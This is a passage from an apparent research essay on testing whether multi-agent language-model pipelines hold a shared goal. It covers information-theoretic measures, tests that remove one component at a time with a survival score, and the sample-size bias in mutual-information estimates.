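| Markov blanket | A change in A's report reaches B only through the orchestrator | A change in A's work can also reach B through the file | A change in A's work reaches B only through the file |
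| Information, per round | The orchestrator has the lowest nC because it reads only short reports | Its nC rises if it also reads the others' notes | No worker stands out, and A* and nC may favour units of different sizes |
| List and Pettit's group agency | No group agent: a new goal takes effect only through the orchestrator | A group agent only if entries in the file bind the orchestrator too | A group agent only if workers keep to joint decisions that they would not make alone |
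| Causal test, if the whole is one agent | Work moves from A to B when the orchestrator next assigns it | Work can also move during a round | Work moves without anyone assigning it |

An analyst can use the same logs to check the first two sources of disagreement. The analyst would calculate A* and nC once per model call and once per round to test whether the time step explains the conflict, then compare runs with ordinary and randomised messages to test whether a subagent that looks autonomous is only following instructions.

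Separating integration from a common goal requires combining two results. If changing A's messages changes what B does, but B leaves A's companies unfinished even when the prompts reward the complete list, the pipeline is integrated without a common goal. If A's messages have almost no effect, but B takes over A's companies as soon as it learns from a public notice that A is slow, that would suggest a common goal with little integration. B could also be following a general habit of finishing incomplete work. The payoffs therefore have to vary, because a habit would persist even when B's prompt rewards only its own half.

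To apply the causal test to the whole pipeline, the researcher would fit a single-agent model to some of the interventions and use it to predict the rest. It should predict better than both a baseline that ignores the interventions and a model in which each process has its own goal. Jørgensen and colleagues let the measure of error depend on the application. They used squared error to fit their model of pollution levels. For other applications, they suggest that the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly predicted probabilities fit the real ones, is probably appropriate. This divergence would suit a pipeline whose outcomes are categories. The researcher should choose the measure and the acceptable error before seeing the results.

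### Removing one component at a time

The most direct way to test where the goal is located is to remove the orchestrator, a worker and the file in turn, each after a randomly chosen round, and check whether the remaining components still pursue the goal. Automatic restarts and saved checkpoints must be turned off. In control runs, the researcher immediately replaces the removed component with a fresh copy that has the same text, to measure how much damage the interruption does by itself.

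The number of correct names at the end gives a simple score:

survival = (result after removal − result if all work stops) / (result without removal − result if all work stops)

Suppose the pipeline has 48 correct names at the time of removal and would normally finish with 120. If it finishes with 102 after losing A, its survival score is (102 − 48)/(120 − 48) = 0.75. If it finishes with only 48 after losing the orchestrator, the score is 0.

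A scheduler that only follows a fixed list of steps could also score well, as in the double-charge job. When the removal happens, the researcher should therefore add a notice to the documents that ten companies have merged into one, which makes their separate lists worthless. The researcher should then check whether the remaining processes drop those companies.

| Component removed | Isolated subagents | Shared memory | No orchestrator |
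|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Pursuit ends, because nobody can combine the reports | Pursuit continues if a subagent finds the goal in the file and takes over | Does not apply |
| One subagent or worker | Orchestrator reassigns the work | Orchestrator reassigns the work, with the lost subagent's notes | Others take over if they pursue the whole list |
| File | Does not apply | Orchestrator continues from its own context | Pursuit of the whole continues if the workers restore contact |

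These predictions follow from the design. If pursuit of the goal ends only when the orchestrator is removed, and a fresh copy with the same text restores it, the goal probably belongs to the orchestrator. Losing a worker with unique access to a database could also end the job, but that would show that the system had lost the means to continue, not the goal. All the processes therefore need the same tools.

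A high score after every removal is harder to interpret. The workers might share a goal as a group, or each might have its own copy of the request, as the ten guessers did. The payoffs also help distinguish these cases. If the remaining workers finish the whole list only when their own prompts reward it, separate goals explain the result. If they keep to an earlier joint decision even though it lowers their own scores, the case for a group goal is stronger. The wipe and fork tests can then show whether the file was enough to preserve that decision.

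The information measures also imply that losing a component that supplies synergistic information should do more harm than losing one whose information is redundant. Riedl and Rosas report that this holds inside single language models. When researchers disabled the attention heads (units that combine information from different parts of a text) with the most synergy, performance on complex tasks fell disproportionately compared with disabling redundant heads. If a pipeline showed the same pattern, that would support using the information measures as a guide to fragility, but it would not show whether the pipeline has a goal.

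### Turning text into categories

The information measures require sorting messages into a few categories, because keeping more detail can distort the estimates. *Information Estimation with Discrete Diffusion* (2026) tested an existing estimator on artificial high-dimensional data whose variables shared little information, and found that it overestimated the amount shared. But the choice of categories can reverse the conclusion about the agent boundary.

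Suppose a worker reports on one of two companies, chosen at random at the start of each job and kept for every round. In each round it follows a new random instruction to write the names in full or as initials. An analyst who records only the company finds an A* of 1 bit and an nC of 0, so the worker looks autonomous. An analyst who records only the format finds an A* of 0 and an nC of 1 bit, so the worker looks entirely dependent. An analyst who records both finds 1 bit for each measure. These results differ only because the analysts recorded different features of the same transcripts.

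*MCIR* (2026), a study of methods for explaining model predictions, recommends that researchers state how they convert data into categories and evaluate that choice separately. For the pipeline, they could decide in advance on two ways to code the messages. One might record each message's content about the work, such as the number of unfinished companies, and the other its form. If the verdict changes between the two codings, it applies to one aspect of the messages, not to the whole process.

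Researchers should also run their analysis on small artificial systems with known answers, such as an AND gate, whose output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the common formula that takes the smaller of two amounts as redundancy gives 0.5 bits of synergy. The alternative formula that Riedl and Rosas describe gives 0.31 bits. Researchers who know these values won't mistake a difference between formulas for a difference between pipelines.

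### How many runs the measures need

Even with good categories, a small number of runs makes unrelated messages look connected. The usual estimate of mutual information replaces each probability with its observed frequency, so chance coincidences count as dependence. For variables with k and m categories and N independent runs, *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) derives an average overestimate that, converted into bits, is approximately

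(k − 1)(m − 1) / (2N ln 2)

With 16 categories for each variable, this is about 0.8 bits at 200 runs and 0.008 bits at 20,000. At 200 runs, two unrelated messages would therefore appear to share about 0.8 bits of information.

The formula is rough at 200 runs, the smaller sample size, because at least 56 of the 256 combinations of categories never occur. *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) gives the same correction only for data in which every combination occurs. If all 256 are equally likely, a direct calculation gives an overestimate of about 0.9 bits, so subtracting the formula's 0.8 bits would leave roughly 0.1 bits of false connection.

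Leakage and nC are harder to estimate because they condition on a third variable. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) shows that the ordinary estimate of conditional mutual information also tends to be too high. Applying the formula within each category of the third variable multiplies the overestimate by the number of those categories. With 16 categories for each of the three variables, the overestimate is about 0.13 bits even at 20,000 runs, so a perfectly sealed boundary would appear to leak.

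The bias also favours large units. Two components with 16 categories each have 256 joint states, and for A* the formula compares those 256 states with 256 next states. At 20,000 runs, it puts the overestimate at more than 2 bits, although the formula is again only rough there. If A* rises when an analyst enlarges the system, this error may account for the entire increase.

Several remedies exist, mostly from brain research, where recordings are also short. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* describes two of them. The researchers sorted neural responses into four categories. They also shuffled the order of the stimuli 100 times and subtracted the information that remained. This correction tends to slightly underestimate strong connections. Riedl's shuffles of the guessing game served a similar purpose.

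Coarser categories reduce the overestimate in the flocking simulation. If a bird's state is its heading, a pair of birds has 16 possible states. With 1,000 runs and 100 predator positions, the formula gives an overestimate of about 1.1 bits. Grouping the predator positions into four quarters reduces it to 0.03 bits.

*Efficient population coding of naturalistic whisker motion in the ventro-posterior medial thalamus* identifies the ratio that matters most for these corrections, the number of trials per stimulus divided by the number of possible responses. The median in its recordings was 18.75. In a pipeline, the message corresponds to the stimulus. With 16 messages and 16 responses, 200 runs give a ratio of about 0.8, and 20,000 runs give about 78. Rounds within one job do not count as separate runs, because each depends on the previous one.

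A simple intervention needs far less data. Suppose that one of two messages from A makes B take over a company in 50% of runs, and the other does so in 70%. With 100 runs of each, the difference is almost three times its standard error, so a researcher would probably detect it. The same effect is only about 0.03 bits, which would be too small to detect with an overestimate of 0.8 bits. With two categories each for the message and the response, the overestimate is about 0.004 bits. A first experiment should therefore measure a few yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether B takes over A's work, and use finer information measures only on channels where an intervention has already shown an effect.
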